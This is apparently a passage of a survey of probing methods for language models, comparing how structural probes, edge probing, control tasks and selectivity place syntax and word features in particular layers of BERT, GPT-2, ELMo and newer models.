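BERT-base's best layer is 7 of 12, and BERT-large's are 15 and 16 of 24. Both are around 60% of the way up, which fits the stretching effect that Tenney and colleagues described. In BERT-large, layer 15 is best for correct links and layer 16 for the other three measures. The two layers differ by less than a point or 0.01, depending on the measure, and Hewitt and Manning give no margins of error, so it is safer to report "layers 15 to 16" than to pick one.

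The scores look less dramatic next to the baselines. Linking each word to the next gets nearly half the links right, because English words so often depend on a neighbour. The random LSTM gets 59.8%, which is about two-thirds of the way from ELMo's context-free vectors to its trained layer 1. Hewitt and Manning found that the random LSTM's trees were mostly simple variations on the chain of neighbours. BERT's 80% is still a large improvement on the random LSTM, but the comparison did not include an untrained BERT. The depth probe also has a high baseline. It identifies the root of 54.3% of sentences from context-free vectors, presumably because a word like "wanted" is often the main verb.

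Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of rows in $B$, which sets the number of dimensions the probe can use. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 rows, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers. With 64 rows, the probe for BERT-large has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with over a million for a square matrix. Most later studies described here use 64 rows. Control tasks, which were introduced later, check more directly what a probe can learn by itself.

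The score depends on how the researcher trains $B$ as well as on the vectors. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) kept the same matrix but replaced the loss with one from ordinary parsing. Their loss compares the total length of the correct tree with that of the predicted one, so it only requires linked words to be near and others far. On the final layer of a multilingual BERT, it raised UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the original probe had the better distance correlation in all nine. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, which researchers already understand from work on parsing. They tested only one layer, so it is unclear whether the new loss would also change which layer scores highest.

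### Why a peak differs from an expected layer

Three measures locate dependency syntax at different layers of BERT-large. Edge probing gives an expected layer of 5.7 and a centre of gravity of 13.8, while the structural probe's scores peak at layers 15 and 16.

Part of the gap comes from how the two measures are calculated. Suppose separate probes on layers 0 to 4 of a small model get 40%, 70%, 78%, 80% and 76% of links right, so the peak is at layer 3. If cumulative probes get the same scores except for 80% at layer 4, the expected layer is (30 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 40 = 1.3. The expected layer is low because most of the improvement comes at layer 1, but the residual stream carries that improvement up to layer 3, which adds a little more and so has the highest score. A single-layer peak therefore marks where the accumulated information is easiest for the probe to extract, which may be well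 above the layers that contributed most of it.

The tasks also differ. BERT-large's word embeddings alone give an F1 of 80.2 for naming dependencies, while ELMo's context-free vectors recover only 26.8% of the links. The models and measures are different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that naming a given link is much easier than finding it. Even with identical summaries, there would be little reason to expect the same layer for both tasks.

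Separate probes also let a researcher report the entire curve, including any decline, which is often more informative than the peak. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) trained one structural probe per layer on 13 language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then measured the distance between "what" and the second subject in questions such as "What did she think he ate?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she see him eat?". The tree distance is two links in the intended parse of all three.

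Chen and Chin used the "see" questions as the baseline and calculated the extra distance in each of the other two types. The two effects did not peak at the same layer in any of the 13 models. The extra distance in the "think" questions was significant at 94% of layers in the median model, so reporting only its peak would make a widespread effect look local. They call reporting only the peak "opportunistic" and instead give the share of layers at which an effect holds.

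### The order in which a tree appears

A UUAS for the whole tree can't show whether some parts of it appear in earlier layers than others. *Derivational Probing* tests three possible orders. In a bottom-up order, links within phrases appear first and links between the main verb and its direct dependents appear later. A top-down order is the reverse, and in a parallel order both kinds appear together.

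The experiment used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with 40,000 for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. An automatic parser, spaCy, supplied the trees. Each sentence followed one of four patterns, such as subject, verb, object ("The concert caused a major stir"). The researchers trained cumulative structural probes and built the complete tree from each probe's distances. They then calculated UUAS and an expected layer separately for each part, averaging over five training runs.

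In both BERT models, the main verb's links came last in all four patterns, which supports the bottom-up order. But in GPT-2 small and medium, the expected layers of the different parts were close together, which looks more like the parallel order. GPT-2 is a decoder, so each word's vector can draw only on that word and earlier ones, whereas an encoder like BERT also uses later words. For example, GPT-2's vector for "caused" can't draw on "stir", which comes later. *Derivational Probing* cautions that its method follows changes across layers and cannot capture how a decoder builds a tree from left to right.

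A second experiment tested whether the timing matters for grammar. It paired sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" with ungrammatical versions using "avoids". BERT-base gave the grammatical version a higher probability in 984 of 1,000 cases, and BERT-large in 983. The main verb's links tended to appear earlier in BERT-base's failures than in its successes, but later in BERT-large's failures. *Derivational Probing* infers that there is an optimal range of layers for forming these links.

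That conclusion is fragile because it depends on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the pattern reverses between them. An optimum in the middle could explain both results, but so could chance or some other feature of the difficult sentences. The researchers did not change the timing to see whether agreement improved.

### What misleads the probe

Hewitt and Manning's scores are averages over ordinary newspaper sentences, in which most links are short. Hewitt's essay shows four sentences with extra nouns between the subject and the verb, and the BERT-large probe keeps the subject and verb close in all of them. He left a comprehensive study for later. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues carried one out in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) and got less favorable results.

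The researchers trained probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They used the original structural probe and the Polar Probe from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), which, unlike the original, also represents the type and direction of a link by the angle between vectors. They tested both probes on natural English and on 80,000 generated sentences that varied one feature at a time.

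Accuracy on the link between a subject and its verb fell sharply when words separated them. Three words between the two reduced it by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 in sentences with adverbs before the verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree. At depth 10 in natural sentences, the trained probes did about as well as raw distances between the model's vectors, which use no trained matrix.

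The probe makes errors even in simple sentences when another noun is near the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tends to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet", and it misparsed more than half of the sentences of this form. Errors were more common when the two nouns agreed in number, as in "the key to the cabinet", and when the verb had the wrong form. BERT-large made these errors somewhat less often than the decoders.

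The predictability of the words made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues took this to suggest that probes should generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to long or deep links, but they also cite *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) as evidence that probes generalise poorly to nonsense.

Failures on long links may come from the probe rather than the language model. Most links in the training data connect adjacent words, so a probe can reduce its loss by favouring neighbours. The model may also encode long links in a form that no linear map can extract, or may represent them poorly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also uses only layer 16, chosen on the basis of earlier work, so it doesn't show whether long links are easier to recover in other layers.

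### Linear distance across models

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, examined that question at nearly every depth of five models. For most models, they probed the vectors twice per layer, after attention and again after the MLP. They used the Penn Treebank and 64-row probes for all five, so the peaks are easier to compare than those from separate studies. The relative depths in the table are calculated from the positions they report.

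| Model | Type | Layers | Best position | Relative depth | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | 12 | midway through layer 8 | 63% | 81.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | encoder | 12 | end of layer 9 | 75% | 78.8 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 22 | midway through layer 15 | 66% | 76.2 |
| GPT-2-base | decoder | 12 | midway through layer 8 | 63% | 77.6 |
| GPT-J-6B | decoder | 28 | end of layer 8 | 29% | 78.3 |

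BERT-base peaks within one layer of where Hewitt and Manning found its peak. Four of the models peak between 60% and 75% of the way up, but GPT-J peaks less than a third of the way up. Being a decoder can't fully explain GPT-J's early peak, because GPT-2 is also a decoder and peaks at the same depth as BERT-base. "Syntax is in the middle layers" is a reasonable summary of the older and smaller models, but it may not hold for a new one.

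The exact positions are somewhat uncertain because Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point and did not test how much the scores vary between training runs. In GPT-2, rescaling the vectors with layer normalisation before probing moved the peak down by half a layer but changed the best score by only 0.14 points.

They also scored each of 42 grammatical relations separately. In all five models, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions such as "as well as" did best. Adverbial clauses did worst, and 10% of their links span 17 words or more. Clausal complements, as in "I think he needs cookies", were one exception to the pattern, because BERT-base's accuracy on them hardly changed with distance.

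Distance was not the only influence. Relations also scored worse when their heads, the words on which the others depend, were more varied in meaning. To measure this variety, Vigneaux and colleagues used a form of entropy that treats similar words as partly the same:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\, p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of a relation's heads that are word $x$, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of two words' vectors, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads, the entropy is 1 bit when they are unrelated and 0 when their vectors point in the same direction. Together with the average and spread of the logarithm of distance, this measure accounted for 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base and 61% to 75% in the other models. A tree that appears at a given layer is therefore a mixture of easy and hard relations, and a treebank with more adverbial clauses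 could produce a different curve.

As a check, Vigneaux and colleagues probed a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. The best layer recovered only 9.3% of links, and no layer stood out. This is good evidence that the probe cannot produce trees from just any vectors. The effect of distance also nearly vanished, which they take as evidence that the effect isn't an artefact of the measure or the treebank. That inference is weaker, because accuracy near 9% cannot fall much as distance grows.

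In BERT-base, deeper layers were better at recovering long links. Vigneaux and colleagues see this as support for the bottom-up order in *Derivational Probing*, but it could also mean that the main verb's links appear later because they are longer, not because they are higher in the tree. In "The concert caused a major stir", the link from "caused" to "stir" spans three words, while the links inside "a major stir" span one or two. The link between "concert" and "caused" can help distinguish the two explanations because it belongs to the main verb but joins adjacent words. If it appears as early as the link between "major" and "stir", distance is the better explanation.

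## Choosing the words, the vectors and the test sentences

Rescaling GPT-2's vectors moved its syntactic peak by only half a layer. Before training a probe, researchers also decide whether the model processes a word alone or in a sentence, which of its vectors to save and which examples to keep for testing. These decisions can matter more than rescaling.

### Words alone and words in context

A part-of-speech probe needs sentences, because a word like "start" can be a noun or a verb. For properties that belong to a word in general, such as how common or concrete it is, the researcher can run a word like "lemon" through the model alone, put it inside a stock question, or put it in many different sentences and average its vectors. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) compares these three methods on 58 features and ten models.

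The features come from psychNorms, a database that combines dozens of studies of words. Some features describe usage, such as a word's frequency in newspapers. Most record people's responses, including how pleasant they find a word, how strongly they link it to taste or touch, and how quickly they recognise it. Five of the models, including BERT-large, are encoders with 24 layers, and five, including Qwen3-32B, are decoders with 24 to 64 layers.

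If $h_\ell(w, c)$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ for word $w$ in context $c$, the three methods are

$$e_\ell^{\text{iso}} = h_\ell(w, \emptyset), \qquad e_\ell^{\text{temp}} = h_\ell(w, s_{\text{temp}}), \qquad e_\ell^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} h_\ell(w, s_i)$$

The template $s_{\text{temp}}$ is "What is the meaning of the word lemon?", with "lemon" replaced by each word in turn. The 50 sentences $s_i$ are random examples from C4, a large collection of web text.

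Tikhomirova and Wulff fitted a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, for every combination of feature, model, layer and method. They used random sets of 4,000 words, fitted the probe on four-fifths of each set and tested it on the rest. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in a feature that the probe predicts for new words.

Context improved the scores for all 58 features and raised the median $R^2$ by 0.106. Scores for isolated words varied more from layer to layer and peaked later than scores for words in either kind of context, which stayed at 80–90% of their peak across large parts of each network. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that switching methods made about as much difference as switching models.

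Averaging 50 vectors should cancel some of the noise from individual sentences, which could raise the scores by itself. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the template, which uses only one sentence, also beat isolated words. Tikhomirova and Wulff infer that a linear probe can read these features more easily once the model has processed the word in context.

A researcher who used isolated words might therefore report that a model encodes concreteness in its later layers, while one who used sentences would find it in almost every layer. When most layers score within 20% of the best one, identifying the best layer is not very informative, and it is better to report how many layers fall within that range.

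### Subtracting a negative score

Tikhomirova and Wulff's main measure is a form of selectivity, the real score minus the score on a control task. They made the control by shuffling a feature's values among the words and fitting the probe again:

$$R^2_{\text{sel}} = R^2_{\text{obs}} - R^2_{\text{rand}}$$

The shuffled values have nothing to do with the words, so a score of about zero might seem likely. The actual scores ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. They can be negative because $R^2$ compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the mean $\bar{y}$:

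$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

With shuffled values, the probe can learn only accidental patterns in its training words. These patterns don't hold for new words, so the probe's predictions for them stray from the mean and have larger errors than the constant guess. The more the probe overfits, the lower this score falls.

Subtracting a negative shuffled score raises selectivity, and raises it more at layers where the probe overfits more. Suppose layer 12 has a real score of 0.50 and a shuffled score of −0.10, while layer 22 has 0.53 and −0.02. Layer 22 has the higher real score, but layer 12 has the higher selectivity, 0.60 against 0.55.

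This seems to have happened often in the encoders. The last fifth of their layers contains 29.66% of the best layers by raw fit but only 7.41% by selectivity. The best layer can move to an earlier one only if the shuffled score is lower there. So in at least 22% of the encoder cases, an earlier layer had the highest selectivity because the probe overfitted more there.

Some correction is reasonable because overfitting also lowers the real score, but the full subtraction probably overcorrects. When the probe explains part of the real variation, it can overfit only the remainder, whereas shuffled values are all noise. The size of the bonus also depends on the ridge penalty, which Tikhomirova and Wulff kept between 1,000 and 10,000. A much heavier penalty would pull the predictions for shuffled values towards the mean and their score towards zero.

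The control also measures something different from the usual one for classifiers. Every test word here is new, so memorising labels can't help the probe, as it can in the usual control, where the same words appear in training and testing.

Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that the final layers are rarely the best place to read these features. The evidence is strong for decoders, because the last fifth of their layers contains less than 1% of the best layers by either raw fit or selectivity. It is weaker for encoders, whose last fifth contains more of the best layers than an even spread would give (about 20%) by raw fit, but fewer by selectivity. Papers that report selectivity should also report raw fit.

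### The order of the features

The models nevertheless agreed to some extent on which features come before others. To locate a feature, Tikhomirova and Wulff used a centre of mass:

$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_\ell (\ell/L)\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

Here $\Delta_\ell$ is the selectivity at layer $\ell$ minus the lowest selectivity at any layer, and $\ell/L$ is relative depth. Unlike Tenney and colleagues' expected layer, this measure uses a separate probe for each layer and weights each layer by its score rather than by the improvement over the layer below.

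Frequency and other measures of usage appeared in earlier layers than pleasantness, concreteness and social meaning. With vectors averaged over sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings of the features was above 0.30, and it exceeded 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. The agreement remained when Tikhomirova and Wulff left out the frequency and semantic-diversity features, which come from text counts. The correlations were noisier with isolated words.

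A correlation of 0.30 is modest, so "shared order" describes two encoders or two decoders better than one of each. Ranks also don't measure how far apart features are, and with profiles this flat, neighbouring features may have nearly the same centre of mass. Each correlation compares two models under the same extraction method, so it can't show that isolated words and words in sentences give the same order.

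### Which vector represents a word

When a tokenizer splits a word such as "pineapples" into pieces, a researcher who wants one vector for the word has to choose one piece's vector or combine them. Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged the vectors. Other studies in this section use the vector of the first or last piece. Each study uses only one method, so none of them shows how much the choice changes the layer-by-layer results.

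Using the first piece's vector to represent a word is riskier for decoders. If "pineapples" is split into "pine" and "apples", an encoder can carry information from the second piece back to the first, but a decoder can't, so its vector for "pine" contains nothing about the rest of the word at any layer. Plural and tense endings come last in English words, so the first piece is a particularly poor choice for grammatical properties.

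A probe for a property of two words also needs a way to combine their vectors. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to name the smallest phrase that contains two given words. For RoBERTa, joining the two vectors end to end gave an accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 63.9% for averaging them. Averaging did worse than using the left-hand word alone, which gave 66.5%. The average discards the order of the two words and cancels numbers of opposite sign. These probes used all the layers at once, so the results don't show whether the way of combining vectors affects the ranking of layers.

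Researchers also choose between a layer's full output, which includes what earlier layers added, and the output of its attention alone, before the model adds it to the residual stream. A part-of-speech score could therefore stay high through every layer for full outputs but fall after a few layers for attention outputs. Li and Subramani's *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares the two in recent models. Tikhomirova and Wulff used full outputs, so their profiles may be flat partly because later layers retain information from earlier ones.

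A decoder's vector for a word contains no information from later words, so the first word of a sentence has the same vector in every sentence it begins. The template largely avoids this problem because seven words precede the target and only a question mark follows it. In ordinary sentences, encoders have more context than decoders, so a difference between their layer profiles may partly reflect how much context each had.

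### Word identity in the deeper layers

To represent a whole sentence, researchers usually average all its token vectors or use the vector of its last token. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods at every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built to produce sentence vectors.

The test uses a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that repeats most of the words but changes the meaning. For example, the sentence could be "Disney bought Pixar", the paraphrase "Pixar was bought by Disney" and the distractor "Pixar bought Disney". A layer passes if its vectors for the sentence and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its vector for the distractor.

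With averaged vectors, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered, while with last-token vectors it usually stayed flat or rose slowly over those layers. The choice of vector changed the shape of the curve as well as its height, so a researcher who used only averages might report a loss of meaning in the middle layers that doesn't appear with last-token vectors.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the input token from its hidden vector. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the output. This counts against the common view that a model steadily replaces words with meanings. Scores on many standard tests of sentence meaning dipped over roughly the same middle layers, so the loss of word identity there did not come with better semantics.

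This creates a possible confound for layer maps. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech and entity type, and it is easier to read at some layers than at others. A curve for parts of speech could therefore rise or fall partly because word identity becomes easier or harder to read. Rizwan and colleagues did not test for this, but researchers can do so with a test set in which word identity does not help predict the label.

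### Words the probe has already seen

Most of the words in a probe's test sentences also occur in its training sentences, so the probe can get many labels right by memorizing the labels those words had in training. Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021), in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, measured how well memorization alone performs on four edge-probing tasks. Their rule gives each item the label it had in training and gives a new item a random label, drawn in proportion to the training frequencies. The table gives micro-averaged F1.

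| Task | Memory rule | Linear probe on BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.7 | 96.1 |
| Entity type | 73.3 | 93.1 |
| Semantic role | 44.5 | 81.1 |
| Coreference | 78.1 | 81.2 |

The coreference result has more to do with unbalanced labels than with memory. In 78.3% of the test pairs, the two expressions do not refer to the same thing, so always answering "no" is right about as often as the memory rule. Another shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the two expressions are identical, scores 70.2.

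When probe scores can vary this little, they can hide a real difference between vectors. To show this, Ray Choudhury and colleagues used Quoref, a set of questions most of which require the reader to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They trained all of one BERT model on these questions, and in a second model they froze BERT and trained only the layers that produce the answer. The first model reached an F1 of 69.5 on Quoref and the second 10.2, yet their coreference probes scored 83.1 and 81.7.

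Separating the two labels made the difference visible. Compared with the original BERT, the best retrained encoder gained 13 points on pairs that corefer and lost about one on pairs that don't. Two layers of one model could differ in the same way, so a flat coreference curve is weak evidence that the layers are alike.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, extended the analysis to 17 datasets. They classed 97% of part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank as open to memorisation, but only 3% of relation items. They removed such items from the test sets and compared BERT with a copy with random weights. On OntoNotes parts of speech, a linear probe's accuracy fell from about 97% to 82% with the trained model, and from about 62% to 17% with the random one. Most of the random model's original accuracy had therefore come from words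 the probe had memorised in training.

Both studies probed only the top layer, which Ray Choudhury and colleagues joined to the first, so they show large changes in scores but not how the layers rank. If a probe labels the familiar words correctly at every depth, removing them multiplies every gain in a series of cumulative scores by the same factor, which leaves Tenney and colleagues' expected layer unchanged. If the probe remembers words better at some layers than at others, removing the familiar ones can change a map based on single-layer scores.

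### Tests that are harder than the training

In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) examined every layer of BERT-base. They trained probes on easy examples and tested them on hard ones, using several definitions of "hard". The tasks were tagging parts of speech and labelling dependencies. Each probe had one small hidden layer, and they represented any word split into several pieces by its last piece.

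| What makes an example hard | Training examples | Test examples | Effect across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long sentence | under 17 words | over 29 words | small drop for parts of speech; up to 8 points for dependencies, at layer 10 |
| Long dependency | neighbouring words | words at least five places apart | at most 46% at any layer |
| Unusual part of speech | word has its most frequent tag | word has another tag, or is new | lowest layers do worst |
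| Slow to learn | probe learns it quickly | probe learns it slowly | accuracy keeps falling in higher layers |
| High loss | low loss | high loss | part-of-speech accuracy collapses at layers 6 to 8 |

The last three splits changed the ranking of layers as well as the scores. Under the usual test, part-of-speech accuracy is high in nearly every layer, so the layers differ little. When the test words have unusual tags, accuracy is very low in the early layers and much higher in the later ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann took this to mean that the probe relies on the word itself in the first layers and on more general information later.

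Part of that result follows from the design. At layer 0 a word has one vector, so a probe can do little better than choose the word's usual tag, and the test set consists of cases where that tag is wrong or unknown. Probes on the first few layers also do badly, which is more informative because attention has already added context there. This suggests that some of the early success on ordinary tests comes from recognising words, and that resolving words like "start" takes more layers than an average over all words implies.

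The other two changes of ranking are harder to interpret. Layers 6 to 8 are normally the best for parts of speech, but they collapse on high-loss examples. These examples were selected because probes of the same design get them wrong, so the test is close to circular, as Kunz and Kuhlmann recognise. In the slow-to-learn split, the training set may lack whole patterns that the probe needs.

Splitting dependencies by length helps show whether failures on long links come from the probe or from the language model, a question the structural probe left open. In a milder version of this split, a probe trained on links of one or two places reached at most 62% on the long ones, while a probe trained on links of every length reached up to 85%. BERT's vectors must therefore contain much of the information, which the first probe had not learned to use. However, this evidence covers only naming links,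 not finding them.

Besides relying on familiar words, probes may learn from neighbouring words, whose identity a contextual vector also carries. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) raised this possibility in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*. For example, a probe could label an unfamiliar word as a noun because the word's vector encodes a nearby "the", without using any deeper syntax.

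### Nonsense sentences

Another way to remove the clues that familiar words give a probe is to change a sentence's words but keep its structure. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, by Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell, replaced words with invented ones that could take the same grammatical form. "It wants a fresh start" would become something like "It plims a drusk thobe". The parse tree stays the same, so a probe that responds only to syntax should do equally well on both sentences.

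They trained two kinds of probe on normal English, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on the nonsense. The first was a version of the structural probe that uses a parsing loss. Its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, although with BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The second was the original structural probe, measured by distance correlation. With BERT, its lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. With GPT-2, its correlation fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

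Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the poor results may have come from the probes, which had never trained on such sentences. Tokenisation may also have contributed. Tokenisers are likely to split invented words, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first piece of each split word. If GPT-2's tokeniser split "plims", the first piece would lack the ending that marks the word as a verb, which could help explain why GPT-2 did worst.

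Hall Maudslay and Cotterell probed every fourth layer, chose the one that did best on ordinary sentences, and reported results on the nonsense sentences for that layer only. Their experiment therefore doesn't test how the layers rank on nonsense, and another layer might have given better results on the invented words.

Arps and colleagues tested the probe more fairly by training it on nonsense too. They built the nonsense from real words, which the models had already learned. Their procedure swaps single words that have the same part of speech and the same kinds of dependency links, although their abstract describes swapping constituents. One resulting sentence is "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group". They made two versions of the Penn Treebank, one with a third of the words replaced and the other with two-thirds.

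The scores fell much less. For RoBERTa, accuracy at naming the smallest phrase containing two words was 82.8% on the original text and 77.4% when both training and test sentences had two-thirds of their words replaced. F1 for rebuilding whole constituent trees fell further, from 82.6 to 72.8, but was still 28 points above a BERT with random weights. Arps and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss may come from swaps that broke the grammar. Together the two studies suggest that ordinary probes rely partly on meaning, but that much of the syntax can be read without it.

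Arps and colleagues published layer curves only for the original text, where the middle layers did best, so this study also leaves open whether the ranking changes. They did compare which individual numbers in the vectors mattered most to the probes that mark where phrases begin and end. Only 16% of the top 1% for the original text were also in the top 1% for the most heavily altered version. This low overlap could mean that syntax without meaning is encoded elsewhere, perhaps in different layers. It could also reflect redundancy, because a random 20–30% of the numbers was enough for nearly full accuracy, and many different sets would have worked equally well. Separate probes for each layer of the altered treebank would show whether the syntactic peak moves.

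## Choosing the probe and its control

In the earlier example of "start", a nonlinear probe found the noun–verb distinction at layer 4 and a linear probe found it at layer 5. A stronger probe can detect more, but it can also learn more from its own training data, which makes its score weaker evidence about the language model. Researchers have proposed several corrections, and the choice of correction can change which layer scores best.

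### How a probe can learn the task itself

A probe trains on hand-labelled words, so it can learn about parts of speech from the labels as well as from the vectors. John Hewitt's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a network to classify a camera's photographs. Even if the network does well, that doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images. If a layer's vectors preserve the whole sentence, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn anything from them that it could learn from the sentence itself.

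A probe may also rely partly on structure in the layer's vectors and partly on memorised labels for individual words. Suppose the vectors identify each word and separate nouns from other words, but don't otherwise distinguish verbs from adjectives. The probe can memorise that "bought" is a verb and "fresh" is an adjective. It will then score well on all three categories, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the layer represents the difference between verbs and adjectives.

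### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the vectors of a real task and replaced its labels with random ones. They drew one label for each word type (distinct word in the vocabulary) and gave it to every occurrence of that word in the training and test sentences.

| Word in context | Real label | Control label |
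|---|---|---|
| "a fresh **start**" | noun | adverb |
| "to **start** a business" | verb | adverb |
| "it **wanted**" | verb | determiner |
| "she **wanted**" | verb | determiner |

The language model cannot have learned these labels, because Hewitt and Liang invented them. A probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. It can only guess the label of a word that doesn't occur in the training sentences, so the highest possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in training. Hewitt and Liang drew the 45 labels in proportion to how often the real tags occur.

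They then trained a second probe of the same design on the control labels and subtracted its accuracy:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, which has two LSTM layers above its word vectors. On layer 1, a linear probe got 97.2% of part-of-speech tags right and 71.2% of control labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe has about 1.07 million weights to the linear probe's roughly 46,000, and the extra capacity added 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and 21.6 on the control task.

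Multilayer probes don't have to be this large. With 10 hidden units, the probe still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, while its control accuracy fell to 80.6%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably raise selectivity, although it was the most popular way to limit probes at the time.

The linear probe's advantage is less clear for syntax. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to pick the word on which each word depends. The control task gives each word type one of three random rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear: it scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a single matrix. On layer 1 it found 89.0% of the real links, compared with 92.3% for a probe with one hidden layer, which suggests that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the information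 about the tree. But the probe with the hidden layer had a selectivity of −0.7, meaning it was slightly more accurate on the random rules than on the real syntax.

### A reversal between ELMo's two layers

Hewitt and Liang then compared the layers. The control accuracies in this table come from subtracting selectivity from accuracy.

| Task | Probe | ELMo layer | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
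|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| | multilayer | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | | 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Dependency link | bilinear | 1 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| | | 2 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| | multilayer | 1 | 92.5 | 93.5 | −1.0 |
| | | 2 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 1.4 |

Layer 1 has the higher accuracy in all four comparisons, but layer 2 has the higher selectivity in three. A researcher would therefore place parts of speech at layer 1 if ranking layers by accuracy, but at layer 2 if ranking them by selectivity. The bilinear probe is the exception to layer 2's higher selectivity, although the paper's text describes layer 2 as more selective for every probe.

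Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, and that probes use word identity as a clue to part of speech. Layer 1's lead in accuracy might then have little to do with how well it represents parts of speech. Hewitt writes in an essay that the result reopens the question but doesn't confirm this explanation.

Selectivity is better suited to comparing probes on one layer than to ranking layers. In the table, moving the linear probe from layer 1 to layer 2 lowers real accuracy by 0.6 points and control accuracy by 6.0, so selectivity rises only because control accuracy falls. If two layers represented parts of speech equally well, the one where word identity was harder to read would still have higher selectivity. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues overstate the case when they write that high selectivity indicates that a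 representation genuinely encodes the property.

Selectivity helps explain why a probe can be as accurate on an untrained model as on a trained one. The multilayer probe tagged 97.1% of words correctly on a version of ELMo with untrained LSTM layers, and 97.0% on layer 2 of the trained model. Its selectivity, however, was 1.6 on the untrained vectors and 8.8 on the trained layer. The probe had much easier access to word identity in the untrained model, so similar accuracies can have different sources.

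Subtracting the control score doesn't always change the trend. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked probes as a language model trained and found that control scores hardly changed. For parts of speech and entities, the selectivity curve was nearly the accuracy curve shifted down. For dependency length and tree depth, selectivity was negative because the control's labels, which are fixed for each word, were easier to predict than values that depend on context. It still rose steadily during training, so negative selectivity is poor evidence that a property is absent.

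A control also has to match the shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden vector from a model's written reasoning will work. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so position is the main shortcut. The control therefore gives one random label to each position instead of each word.

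### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that researchers should prefer weak or selective probes. Their argument starts from the premise that the goal of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a property $T$ and a hidden vector $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

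Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. A probe's average error in bits can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The probe with the lowest error gives the tightest bound. On this premise, a researcher should use the most accurate probe available, however large, and there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the structure.

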